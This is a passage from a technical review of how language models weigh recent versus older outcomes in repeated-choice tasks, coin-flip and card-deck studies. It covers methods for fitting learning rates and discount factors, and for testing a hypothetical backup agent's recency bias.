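The models' curves looked most like that of the last-winner rule. They rarely took the gamble on the trial right after a loss, but by the second trial the loss had almost no effect on their choices. In the rare-gain task they usually took the gamble right after a +10, and this effect had also nearly disappeared one trial later. None of the models showed the slow wave that people show after a rare event.

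Horowitz and Plonsky also compared each choice with what three simple players would have done. The first is the last-winner player, and the second picks the option with the best average payoff so far. The third, called win-stay lose-shift, repeats its last choice if that choice brought a positive payoff and otherwise switches, regardless of the other option's payoff. The table shows how often each group's choices matched those of each player.

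| Player and task | GPT-4o mini, chat | GPT-4o mini, log | Gemini 1.5 Flash, chat | Gemini 1.5 Flash, log | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last winner, average of all tasks | 78% | 82% | 91% | 84% | 67% |
| Win-stay lose-shift, average of all tasks | 88% | 71% | 76% | 62% | 50% |
| Best average so far, average of all tasks | 51% | 61% | 57% | 67% | 65% |
| Last winner, rare loss | 91% | 98% | 94% | 81% | 67% |
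| Last winner, rare gain | 56% | 76% | 96% | 93% | 69% |
| Win-stay lose-shift, rare gain | 92% | 44% | 27% | 28% | 22% |
| Last winner, opposed payoffs | 100% | 87% | 100% | 88% | 58% |

Agreement with the last-winner player can happen by chance, as with people's 67% in the rare-loss task. An agent that ignored outcomes and took the gamble 90% of the time would agree on 82% of trials. GPT-4o mini with the log also took the gamble 90% of the time but agreed on 98% of trials, so it was clearly reacting to the last outcome. The opposed task is easier to interpret, because an agent that ignored outcomes would agree about 50% of the time however often it chose B. In that task, the models agreed 87% to 100% of the time and people agreed 58% of the time.

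The choice rate and the agreement rate can also be combined to estimate how an agent behaves just after a loss. In the rare-loss task, let b be the share of trials on which it takes the gamble and a its agreement with the last-winner player. Let p be the chance that it takes the gamble after a gain, and q the chance that it does so after a loss. Since losses occur on about a tenth of trials,

b = 0.9p + 0.1q

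a = 0.9p + 0.1(1 − q)

Subtracting the second equation from the first and rearranging gives

q = (b − a + 0.1) / 0.2

For GPT-4o mini with the log, this is (0.90 − 0.98 + 0.1) / 0.2, or 10%. It is 15% for Gemini with the log and 5% for both models in the chat format. Rounding in the published figures could move each estimate by about five percentage points. People took the gamble about 64% of the time after a loss, far more often than either model, even though the overall choice rates are fairly close.

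#### Where the last-winner rule fails

GPT-4o mini in the chat format is the main exception. In the rare-gain task it took the gamble 49% of the time, and it agreed with win-stay lose-shift on 92% of trials but with the last-winner player on only 56%. On its own, the 49% rate would look like indifference, or perhaps like less underweighting than people showed.

Under win-stay lose-shift, the sure 0 doesn't count as a win, so the player switches to the gamble. The gamble usually pays −1, so the player switches back, staying with the gamble only after a +10. The player therefore alternates most of the time and takes the gamble on 53% of trials (1 ÷ 1.9), close to what GPT-4o mini did. The model seems to have beaten people at this task because it kept switching, not because it gave the rare gain more weight.

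The two rules are hard to tell apart in the other tasks. With opposed payoffs, they always predict the same choice. In the rare-loss task, they differ only after an agent has played safe and seen the gamble lose, which happened on about 1% to 3% of trials. Averaged over all four tasks, win-stay lose-shift is the better fit for GPT-4o mini in the chat format, at 88% against 78%. Both rules depend only on the previous trial, so this is still evidence of a very short memory. But a win-stay lose-shift player also ignores what the other option would have paid, the information that full feedback is meant to supply.

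Gemini with the log is a different kind of exception. It chose B 96% of the time in the matched task, while a player who always picked the last winner and flipped a coin after ties would choose B only 75% of the time. Gemini may have used older outcomes or just stayed with B when neither option paid. Horowitz and Plonsky think restating the full history slightly reduces the recency bias. They suggest the bias could come from training models to predict the next word, since recent text usually matters most in a conversation, but none of their tasks tests that explanation.

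### Choices that can mislead

A tester who copies this procedure has to settle several details, most of which can change the result. For each detail, the table lists either a second version to run or an extra number to report.

| Detail | Original version | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs | Options 0.1 apart, with gains and losses | A larger rare loss; the same payoffs with a constant added |
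| Goal | None in the shared introduction | An instruction to maximise total points |
| Feedback | Payoffs of both options | Payoff of the chosen option only |
| History | Chat messages or a full log | The format the working agent will read |
| Option order | Balanced across runs | Choice rates for each order separately |
| Temperature | 0.2, 1 and 2 | The number of invalid replies at each setting |
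| Reply | One character | Reasoning before the choice |
| Number of runs | 40 per set-up and task | The spread of choice rates across runs |

If the rare loss were changed from −10 to −20, a last-winner player would still take the gamble 90% of the time. But the gamble would now lose 1.1 points a trial on average, and someone who always took it would finish ahead in about 2% of runs instead of 45%. If a model kept taking it, a near tie between the options could no longer explain the choice.

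Models may respond more to how often losses occur than to how large they are. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) describes a test with four decks of cards, each offering steady rewards and occasional penalties. The models did nearly as well as possible, but the frequency of penalties affected their choices more than it affected people's.

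The sign of a payoff may also affect a model's choices. In *Semantic Bandits*, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B were much more likely to try a different option after a negative payoff than after a positive one. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did so only in the clothing recommendation scenario. In the rare-gain task, the gamble pays −1 nine times in ten, so a model could be switching away from it because of the minus sign.

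Adding 11 to every payoff would separate these explanations. The safe option would then pay 11, and the gamble 10 or 21. The differences between the options would stay the same, so a last-winner player would still take the gamble 10% of the time. A win-stay lose-shift player would never switch, because every payoff would be positive. The sign of the payoffs also matters in the database example. No outcome there is positive, so a strict win-stay lose-shift agent would make a backup every other night, whatever the log contained.

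**Feedback.** Partial feedback makes a low rate of gambling harder to interpret, because a single early −10 could cause it through the hot stove effect. The test should use the same kind of feedback the working agent will get.

The wording of the feedback can also have a large effect. In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025) had 18 GPT-4o agents choose repeatedly among three routes through a road network, one of which was never slower than the others. When the agents read a chat history with their raw payoffs, an average of about 5 or 8 of them took that route, depending on how much else they were told. When the history instead gave their regret (how much better the best route would have been), the averages rose to about 10 and 18.

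Horowitz and Plonsky found inconsistent differences between presenting the history as a chat and as a log. The log lowered GPT-4o mini's rate of taking the winning gamble by 16 points but raised Gemini's rate of choosing B in the matched task by 29 points. In the routing game, Goodyear and colleagues found that a compact summary of past rounds worked much better than a chat transcript. With raw payoffs, the summary raised the average number of agents on the best route to about 11 or 16. They also noticed from the agents' explanations that agents in the chat format often considered only the previous round. They call this observation anecdotal, but it fits the results of the two-option tasks.

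Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, found smaller effects with newer models. Pairs of agents played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. The researchers presented the history as a table or as a narrative, with or without summary statistics. The largest resulting change in cooperation was 13.8 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 6.2 for GPT-5.2, 2.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.0 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Only the GPT-5.2 result was statistically significant. Ten rounds are much easier to take in than a hundred, so models could still have trouble with a long log.

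A summary of past rewards can even make the test useless. The main prompt in *Semantic Bandits* gave models the average reward of each option so far. That suits a study of exploration, but an average doesn't show the order of the rewards. A model given only averages could not show recency, even if it would rely entirely on the last line of a full log.

**Option order.** Horowitz and Plonsky noticed that the models, GPT-4o mini in particular, somewhat favoured the option presented first. They balanced the order across runs so that this bias wouldn't raise or lower the average rate of choosing B, but it can still affect individual runs. If a model always picked the first option, it would choose B every time in half the runs and never in the other half, and the 50% average would hide the bias.

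Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, found that swapping the order of answers can hide a model's preference for one letter in a test of value judgements. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" 20 times out of 20, and did so again after the researchers swapped the two answers. The combined result was 50%, the same as for a model with no preference. They recommend reporting how many questions get the same letter in both orders. For Opus, the share was 61% in its ordinary subscription client and 22% with reasoning switched on. A model with no preference would score about 34% by chance, so 22% is no evidence of a fixed habit.

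In the repeated-choice tasks, the order of choices also helps show whether a model simply gave the same letter every time. GPT-4o mini's 49% in the rare-gain task could have come from doing that, but its choices agreed with win-stay lose-shift 92% of the time. Runs that always gave the same letter would have agreed only about 5% of the time.

**Temperature.** Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each word. At 0, it always chooses the most probable one. Horowitz and Plonsky found that temperature made very little difference, and Zhang and colleagues found no systematic effect in tasks with two and four options. If 40 runs at a temperature of 0 all use the same sequence of payoffs, they provide little more data than one run, so each run needs its own sequence.

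A high temperature can produce replies that are not valid choices. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* scored these as choices that earned nothing. In one task, Gemini 2.5 earned about 74 rewards in 100 trials at a temperature of 0 but only 50 at a temperature of 2. The paper attributes this drop to invalid replies, which occurred on around 2% of trials. Two invalid replies can directly account for at most two lost rewards, so most of the drop needs another explanation. At a temperature of 2, the model also chose the better option only 65% of the time, compared with 98% at a temperature of 0. Counting invalid replies separately would keep formatting errors from being mistaken for a change of strategy.

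A one-character reply makes choices easy to score, but an agent at work often writes out its reasoning first. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini both ways on choices between two options. When they encouraged it to think out loud before choosing, it chose less randomly and was more likely to try the option it had less information about. This shows that reasoning first can change the same model's choices, but not that it would have removed the last-winner pattern, because the study didn't test recency.

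**Number of runs.** Each choice in a run depends on earlier ones, so a hundred choices from one run are not a hundred independent observations. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents repeatedly delegated work to one of two peers, over 30 runs of 50 rounds. In most runs they ended up delegating almost entirely to one peer, and in many of those it was the worse one, so an average across runs would have described a typical run badly. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits* reports a similar split. With the randomness turned down, 90% to 97% of runs gave at least 80% of their choices to one option, although both options gave rewards equally often.

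Suppose that half of a model's runs always choose B and the other half never do. With 40 runs, the 95% margin of error on the average rate of choosing B is about 15 percentage points. Treating the 4,000 choices in those runs as independent would wrongly reduce it to 1.5 points. With ten runs, the number used in the main experiments of *Semantic Bandits*, the margin would be 31 points, and with 200 runs it would be 7. Ye and colleagues avoided treating choices as independent by counting each run as one observation. They also gave matching runs the same random seed under each condition, which makes it easier to distinguish the condition's effect from chance.

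Results from 2024 models can go out of date quickly. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) reran experiments from mid-2024 in January 2026, using newer models from the same families. The newer models behaved noticeably differently and were better at using a record of past performance to decide which of two agents to bet on. Repeating the rare-loss task on a current model takes only 4,000 short replies for each history format, so there is little reason to rely on the 2024 figures when choosing an agent today.

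## Estimating how quickly a model discounts old evidence

The two models in the repeated-choice test reacted to the last outcome and to almost nothing before it. A simple plot of choices after a loss shows a memory that short, but longer memories are harder to see. An agent might take account of the last five nights or the last fifty, which determines whether a failure on night 70 still affects what it does tonight. Researchers estimate the length of a model's memory with two closely related formulas, and their estimates for language models range from fewer than two outcomes to more than seventy.

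### The learning rate and the discount factor

The delta rule keeps a running estimate, V, of what an option is worth. After each outcome, r, it moves the estimate part of the way towards that outcome:

new V = old V + α(r − old V)

The learning rate, α, is the share of the estimate that the latest outcome replaces. If α is 1, only the last outcome matters. If α is 0.1, the last outcome makes up 10% of the estimate and everything earlier makes up 90%. Each later update shrinks an outcome's share by another tenth, so the weight of an outcome i steps before the latest one is

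α(1 − α)ⁱ

With α = 0.1, the weights are 10%, 9%, 8.1% and so on, down to 0.4% for an outcome thirty steps back. A plain average of ten outcomes also gives the latest one a weight of 10%, so this rule has an effective memory of ten outcomes, or 1/α. (Another definition asks how many outcomes a plain average would need to be equally noisy. The answer is (2 − α)/α, or 19 here, so it helps to check which definition a study uses.)

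A memory of ten outcomes is short when the event is rare. Suppose the database agent scores a failed update as 1 and a clean one as 0, starts with an estimate of 0, and applies the delta rule to its hundred nights. The backup is worth making when the chance of failure is above 0.8%.

| Learning rate α | Effective memory (1/α) | Estimated chance of failure on night 101 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
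| 0.02 | 50 nights | 1.4% | Back up |
| 0.05 | 20 nights | 1.1% | Back up |
| 0.1 | 10 nights | 0.4% | Skip |
| 0.3 | 3.3 nights | Under 0.001% | Skip |

Just after a failure, the agent with α = 0.1 estimates the chance of another at 10% or more, and it makes backups until it has seen about 24 clean nights in a row. If the true failure rate is 2%, that estimate is at least five times too high. But 62% of nights would then follow a clean stretch of that length (0.98²⁴), so the agent would skip the backup more than half the time.

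A discounted Bayesian filter forgets in a similar way. It holds a belief, which is a probability for every possible failure rate θ. Before each new outcome x, it raises the old belief to the power γ, and then it multiplies the result by the probability of x at each rate:

new belief(θ) ∝ P(x | θ) × [old belief(θ)]^γ

(The symbol ∝ means that the probabilities still have to be scaled to add up to 1.) With a discount factor γ of 1, this is ordinary Bayesian updating, and old evidence keeps its full weight. A lower γ flattens the old belief, which makes it less certain and easier for new evidence to change.

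For coin flips, if every rate is equally likely at the start, flattening the belief is the same as multiplying the counts of past heads and tails by γ before adding the new flip. The total count then levels off at

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

A filter with γ = 0.9 therefore has an effective memory of about ten flips, and in the long run it behaves much like a delta rule with α = 0.1. In general, α corresponds to 1 − γ. The two formulas differ at the start of a sequence and when γ = 1, because the filter then gives every flip equal weight, which no fixed learning rate can do.

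### Fitting the formulas to a model's answers

Suppose a model has read ten heads followed by one tail, and we ignore any belief it started with. Weighting every flip equally puts the chance of heads on the next flip at 91%. A filter with γ = 0.9 puts it at 85%, and one with γ = 0.5 puts it at 50%. If the model gives heads a 52% chance, it is acting as if γ were about 0.5.

A single answer is too noisy to rely on, so researchers use a whole sequence of them. They run the filter on the same flips with many values of γ and keep the value whose predictions are closest to the model's. They usually measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), where p is the model's probability for an outcome and q is the filter's. The divergence is zero when the two agree exactly.

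Choices need one more step, because a choice only reveals which option looked better. The usual solution is the softmax rule, which turns a difference in value into a probability of choosing B:

P(B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−τ(V_B − V_A)))

The number τ, called the inverse temperature, describes how consistently the agent picks the option it values more. For any pair of α and τ, a researcher works through the run, updates the values after each outcome, and records the probability that the rule gave to each choice the agent made. The best pair minimises −Σ log P(choice). Halving a small α roughly halves the difference between the values after a few trials, and doubling τ offsets the effect on the agent's choices, so a short run may not be enough to separate the effects of α and τ.

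With partial feedback, the estimate can also depend on how the researcher models the value of an option the agent didn't choose. The basic delta rule leaves that value unchanged. In forgetting Q-learning, which *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* (2025) treats as the most basic model for such data, the value decays.

### When forgetting is the right response

Discounting old evidence is an error only if the odds are stable. For example, a coin might land heads 75% of the time for fifty flips and 25% for the next fifty. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error, in percentage points, of three estimates of the current chance of heads.

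| Estimate | Just before the change | Ten flips after it | Fifty flips after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights (γ = 1) | 6 | 42 | 25 |
| γ = 0.9 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| γ = 0.5 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

The filter with perfect memory is the most accurate while the odds stay the same, but by far the least accurate just after they change. Its final estimate is still about 50% because it has averaged flips from two different coins. The filter with γ = 0.5 adapts within a few flips, but it never becomes accurate because its estimate is based on only about two flips. The right amount of forgetting depends on how often and how much the odds change.

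When the environment changes suddenly, an ideal observer would look for the moment of change and discard only the evidence from before it, so gradual forgetting isn't the best possible response. One standard method, Bayesian online change-point detection, keeps a probability for each possible length of time since the last change. *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (2026) reports that transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models, can learn to adapt this way from sequences with unknown change points, and that they match theoretically optimal methods.

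Language models can respond to a change without such training. In one test from *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), a model read 1,000 numbers scattered around 300, followed by numbers scattered around 700. Its average prediction moved quickly to the new level. Its predictions became much more spread out just after the switch, and the spread took longer to settle. The wider spread is sensible, because a break in the pattern is a reason to be less sure of the next number.

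A change from 300 to 700 is obvious, but a change in the odds of a rare event is hard to detect. The database agent's thirty clean nights are poor evidence that the risk has fallen. An agent that doesn't know whether the odds can change could still have a reason to discount old nights, so for a fair test, researchers should tell it that the odds are fixed.

### Coins and dice that change halfway

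Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) used the coin described above in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. They gave small open models a sentence listing a growing number of flips ("I flipped a coin and it landed on heads, then on tails…") and read the probability of heads directly from the models' output, without letting the models reason first.

Before seeing any example flips, every model favoured heads across 50 wordings of a request for a coin flip. Telling a model the coin's bias often had little effect. Models without instruction tuning (the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests) kept giving heads a probability of about 60% to 80% whatever the stated bias. Showing the models example flips worked better. As few as three brought their predictions noticeably closer to the true odds, but even a hundred didn't bring them all the way.

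Gupta and colleagues concluded that the models update in a broadly Bayesian way and that most errors come from the starting beliefs. But ordinary Bayesian updating didn't match the models' predictions after the change, so the researchers added a discount factor. The table shows the fitted values of this factor, along with the memory length and the weight of the latest flip that each value implies.

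| Model | Fitted γ | Effective memory, 1/(1 − γ) | Weight of the latest flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B-Instruct | 0.31 | 1.4 flips | 69% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.33 | 1.5 flips | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.47 | 1.9 flips | 53% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 2.0 flips | 51% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 3.2 flips | 31% |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | 8.2 flips | 12% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 8.4 flips | 12% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.91 | 11.2 flips | 9% |

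Gupta and colleagues call this a slight discount, which is accurate for the last three models in the table but not for the first four, where the latest flip outweighs all the others combined. They also write that instruction-tuned models generally discount old evidence faster. This is true of Gemma and Llama, but the instruction-tuned Mistral discounts it more slowly than any other model in the table.

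Nine months later, *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters* (Zhang, Yang and Wang, 2025) reported a similar test of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B, with and without instruction tuning. In one task, a six-sided die favoured one face for the first 50 of 100 rolls and a different face for the rest. The other task used a series of numbers with a standard deviation of 1, whose mean dropped from 2 to −2 at the same point. The best-fitting γ was below 1 for every model on both tasks, and the instruction-tuned versions again tended to discount old evidence more.

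Zhang and colleagues then tested how well the discounted filter describes the models, and found that the gap between a model and its best-fitting filter was typically less than 13% of the total error. They attribute the rest to the gap between that filter and the true odds, and conclude that the models update competently but discount old evidence. The percentages are only a rough guide, because Kullback–Leibler divergences don't generally add up to a total. Some of the remaining error is also unavoidable, since nobody can know the new odds on the first roll after a change.

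A more basic problem with using either study as evidence of a bias is that the odds changed in both, so forgetting improved the predictions. An ideal change-point detector given the same flips would also look more like a filter with γ below 1 than like one with perfect memory. Zhang and colleagues found that the models' internal activity fell into two clusters, which separated the steps before the change from those after it almost perfectly. Either a model that detected the change or one that forgot at a steady rate might produce this pattern. A simple way to separate these explanations would be to fit γ to the first fifty flips alone, before there is any reason to forget.

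The two studies give conflicting evidence about the mechanism. Gupta and colleagues found almost no correlation between a model's attention to a group of flips (the weight its network gave that text) and the quality of its estimate. In Llama-3.1-8B on the die task, Zhang and colleagues found a strong correlation of −0.85, with more attention to past rolls going with a closer match to the discounted filter. However, both quantities could change as the history gets longer, which would produce a correlation even if neither affected the other.

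### Card decks with stable odds

The Iowa Gambling Task is a better test of forgetting as an error, because its decks don't change. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* compared five models with 120 people, mostly students, over 80 rounds. The instructions described the decks as treasure chests and said that some were worse than others and that the computer would not change their order. Each round, a player chose one deck and saw only that deck's outcome, which was a reward and sometimes a penalty. The models also had to write a reason before each choice.

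Decks A and B paid high rewards but lost money overall. Decks C and D paid lower rewards but made money, and both had the same long-run return. Within each pair, the first deck had five small penalties in every ten draws and the second had one large penalty.

The study fitted a model in which the value E of each deck changes every round:

E(t) = A × E(t − 1) + u(t)

Here u(t) is the subjective value of what the deck just paid, or zero if the player chose another deck. The study calls A a learning rate, but it works in the opposite way to α. An A of 0 would keep only the latest round and an A of 1 would keep every round at full weight, so A is a discount factor like γ. The table also gives the share of choices from the two good decks in the last ten rounds. Loss aversion is the study's estimate of how much more a loss counts than an equal gain.

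| Player | Mean A | Effective memory, 1/(1 − A) | Deck C (frequent small penalties) | Deck D (rare large penalties) | Loss aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.71 | 3.4 rounds | 32% | 29% | 1.10 |
| GPT-4o | 0.86 | 7 rounds | 27% | 44% | 0.72 |
| o4-mini | 0.90 | 11 rounds | 80% | 15% | 1.49 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.94 | 17 rounds | 9% | 88% | 1.17 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.98 | 45 rounds | 58% | 39% | 1.87 |
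| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.99 | 76 rounds | 40% | 57% | 1.19 |

All five models discounted old outcomes more slowly than people did. An outcome from ten rounds earlier kept about 3% of its original influence on people, 21% on GPT-4o and 88% on Gemini. According to the study's discussion, people weighted recent and past outcomes more evenly than the models did, but the study's equation implies the reverse. These results are hard to reconcile with a general claim that language models respond only to the latest outcome.

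The models also learned to avoid deck B, although the penalty that made it a losing deck came only once in ten draws. In the last ten rounds, people chose one of the two losing decks 38% of the time, compared with 29% for GPT-4o and less than 5% for the other four models. This doesn't necessarily mean the models judged the rare penalty accurately, since the hot stove effect could also have kept them away.

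GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini preferred deck D, the good deck with rarer penalties. GPT-4o did so in all 19 variations of the prompt. A player who underweights rare events would have the same preference, and the high values of A suggest that rapid forgetting isn't the reason. But o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, the two reasoning models, preferred deck C. They also had the highest estimates of loss aversion, so they may have been avoiding deck D's larger single loss. Since the two decks return the same amount, a preference between them shows what kind of loss a model tolerates but not whether it would pay too little to prevent one.

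Perseveration could also affect the values of A. In this equation, a deck's value is a fading sum of its payoffs, not an average. Each profitable draw raises the sum, even if the deck pays the same as before. A model that settles on a good deck and keeps choosing it could therefore appear to have a long memory.

### Why the estimates disagree

Models also differ when the odds are stable, so changing odds cannot be the whole explanation. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) asked people and a wide range of models to find which of four buttons turned red 90% of the time. The others turned red half the time. Each player sampled for 2 to 15 rounds and then gave a final answer.

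Their model of behaviour includes a memory parameter, β. When β is positive, evidence fades with age as it does under a discount factor of e^(−β). When β is zero, all evidence counts equally, and when it is negative, the earliest evidence counts most. Some of the weaker language models had a positive β and others had a negative one. The best performers had a β near zero, and letting a language model reason at length usually moved its β closer to zero.

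Guiomar and colleagues also simulated how much each fault would harm an otherwise optimal player. Stubbornness increased the two kinds of error they measured by 17 to 21 percentage points, and forgetfulness by only 3 to 4. A short memory does little harm in this task because a few draws are enough to identify a button that turns red 90% of the time, but learning about a loss that occurs once in fifty nights requires a much longer memory.

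Reasoning may also account for part of the difference between the coin flips and the card decks. Gupta and Zhang read each model's immediate prediction, while the Iowa models explained themselves before choosing. The Iowa models were also much larger than the open models in the coin and die tests, which have roughly 2 to 8 billion parameters. No study has varied these factors one at a time on the same task, so it isn't clear how much each contributes.

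The clearest evidence that the format matters comes from Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*. Their method doesn't assume a particular pattern of forgetting. They show a model a record of old flips, add m new ones, and measure how much its answer still depends on the share of heads in the old record (a) and how much it depends on the share in the new flips (S). The old record is then worth

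w = m × a/S

new flips. For example, an ideal observer who starts with no preference, sees 64 old flips and then sees 16 new ones has a = 64/82 and S = 16/82, so w is 64. In nine open models that answered without reasoning, a record of 64 flips was worth only 20 to 53 new ones. The figure also depended on the question. For Qwen3-32B, the record was worth 24 flips when the researchers asked how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses, and 53 when they asked about the next toss.

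Llama-3.1-8B allows a direct comparison with the earlier coin-flip study. Li and colleagues found that 64 old flips carried as much weight as 17 new ones in the chat version's prediction for the next flip. A steady discount would need to be about 0.96 per flip to produce this result. Gupta and colleagues fitted a discount of 0.47 to the instruction-tuned version. At that rate, after 16 more flips, the 64 old flips together would carry less than a thousandth of the weight of one new flip.

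The two studies laid out the flips differently. Li and colleagues put the new flips on a separate line, labelled as new observations of the same coin. When they added the same flips to the end of the old line instead, Llama's prediction didn't change, which is the opposite of recency bias. Llama seems to have no single discount factor that a tester could measure once and apply to every log.

The timing of the question can also matter. In *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans*, Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths compared asking for a judgement while the evidence is arriving with asking only at the end. The bias towards early or late evidence ran in opposite directions in models and people. In the repeated-choice test, the model is queried after every outcome, while the database agent reads a finished log and decides once, so a γ estimated from the test may not apply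 to the agent.

Newer models may discount old evidence less. Li and colleagues found that Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 treated 64 flips as worth close to 64, whether they read every flip or only the totals. Three open models that wrote out their reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.5-122B, treated them as worth between 58 and 67. In that reasoning, they counted the old flips, added the new ones and answered from the total, even when they had miscounted. But heads made up between a quarter and three quarters of the flips, so none of these records involved a rare event. In a log with two failures in a hundred nights, a small error could more easily change the decision.

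### Checking a fit by simulation

A fitting program always returns a learning rate, even for an agent that doesn't learn by the delta rule. In the tax experiment, for example, the fitted recency model gave many people a nearly one-trial memory, but it predicted their later choices less well than random recall did. Before interpreting a fitted value, a researcher should simulate the task with the fitted model and check whether it behaves like the agent.

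*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta et al., 2025) shows why predicting the next choice isn't enough. In its task, two options paid 80% and 20% of the time, and the odds swapped after trial 50. A rule that repeats the previous choice predicts a learner fairly well, because learners rarely switch. But when the rule makes its own choices, it stays with the same option after the swap. Centaur, a language model trained on human choices from 160 experiments, had a milder form of this problem. It predicted the choices of a simulated learner better than Llama-3.1-70B did, but adapted less to the swap when making its own choices, and in some runs it never switched.

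The same check raises doubts about the learning rates in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, which fitted a delta rule to GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek. Typical learning rates were 0.09 to 0.22 when both options had a 25% chance of reward, and 0.17 to 0.33 when one had a 75% chance and the other 25%. These rates correspond to a memory of about 3 to 11 outcomes, much longer than the last-winner pattern implies. However, the inverse temperature, τ, was almost always 5, the highest value the researchers allowed.

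Suppose a model has settled on one of two options that each pay 1 a quarter of the time. Whatever the learning rate, its estimate for that option will average 0.25, and its estimate for the other can't be below zero. With τ = 5, the softmax rule gives at most about a 78% chance of staying (1/(1 + e^(−1.25))), so a simulated player would switch on at least a fifth of trials. At the lowest temperature setting, DeepSeek and Gemini switched after only 3% of losses and GPT-4.1 after 9%. The fitted rule can't produce behaviour that rigid, so the fitted learning rates may be compensating for something the rule leaves out, such as perseveration.

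In the rare-loss task, a delta-rule player with full feedback values the gamble at 1 − 11L, where L is the total weight of the losses it remembers, so it avoids the gamble whenever L is above 1/11. After a single loss, L starts at α and is multiplied by 1 − α on each trial without a loss. With α = 0.5, the player avoids the gamble for three trials, as L falls from 0.5 to 0.25, 0.125 and then 0.06. Any learning rate from 0.2 to 0.8 leads it to avoid the gamble for two to four trials. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash mostly returned to the gamble after one trial, which requires a learning rate of about 0.9 or more. A fit of α = 0.5 to their choices would be wrong, because the simulated player would avoid the gamble for too long.

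A second simulation tests the fitting method. The researcher creates artificial players with known learning rates, fits them in the same way as the real data, and checks that the fits recover the known values. Guiomar and colleagues did this for their memory parameter. They also showed that players simulated from their fits matched the real ones closely, with a typical error of about 3 percentage points in how likely the chosen button was to be the right one. But they warn that β is hard to estimate for agents that choose almost at random. If an agent's choices barely depend on the evidence, we can't tell from them which part of the evidence it has forgotten.

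## Telling recency apart from repetition, position and prior beliefs

A model can seem to follow recent outcomes when it is repeating its last choice, favouring the option listed first, or acting on a belief it held before seeing any results. The cleanest check is to show the model the same outcomes in a different order. If the tester has told the model that the odds are fixed, the order carries no information, so any change in the model's choice is an order effect.

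### The same outcomes in a different order

Suppose the database log covers fifty nights without backups, and one update failed. The tester writes three versions of the log, with the failure on night 3, 25 or 48, and for each version asks in a fresh conversation whether to make a backup tonight. The failure rate is 2% in every version, well above the 0.8% at which a backup becomes worthwhile. The table shows the chance of failure that three agents would estimate. Two of them use the delta rule, starting from an estimate of 0.

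| Failure on | Equal weights | α = 0.05 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night 3 | 2%, back up | 0.4%, skip | 0.07%, skip |
| Night 25 | 2%, back up | 1.4%, back up | 0.7%, skip |
| Night 48 | 2%, back up | 4.5%, back up | 8.1%, back up |

A model that overweights recent outcomes therefore backs up more often when the failure is late. Backing up more often when the failure is early would indicate primacy, or extra weight on the first outcomes. A model that neglects the middle would back up after a failure on night 3 or 48 but not on night 25, and a test with only an early and a late version would miss this.

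If the backup rate is the same in all three versions, the model may be weighting the nights equally or not using the log. Two more logs, one with no failures and one with five, would help distinguish these cases, because a model that uses the log should back up more often as failures become more common. The price also matters, because at $40 a model might make the backup every time even if it gave night 3 only half its proper weight. At about $100, the two options have nearly equal expected value, so small differences in weight are more likely to change the choice.

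Three positions are enough to show the main patterns, but a tester can also shuffle the whole record. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes such a test on language models trained to predict people's choices. For each prediction, the researchers shuffled the earlier trials 50 times and measured how much the predicted probabilities varied. In one task, people picked the odd one out of three unrelated objects, so the order of earlier trials was irrelevant, and the models' predictions hardly changed. In the other, each offer depended on the person's previous answer, and shuffling changed the predictions, as it should. The second task is a useful precaution because a model that ignored all earlier trials would pass the first test.

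Other models are less stable. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) reports a test on 3,059 factual questions, each with 3 to 60 pieces of evidence in no meaningful order. Averaging a model's predictions over several orders raised the probability of the correct text by about 11% for Qwen2.5-7B and 1% for Llama-3.1-8B. The average can't score worse than a typical single order on this measure, so the gain mainly indicates how much order matters to each model. The gain doesn't show which positions affect predictions most, and neither study tested a record of gains and losses.

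Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, found a possible sign of middle neglect inside Llama 3.1 70B. The model played a repeated two-action game against an opponent whose strategy never changed. In round 15, the researchers used probes, simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activity, to recover what the opponent had done in each earlier round. The opponent's actions were easiest to recover for the first and last of those rounds and hardest for the middle ones.

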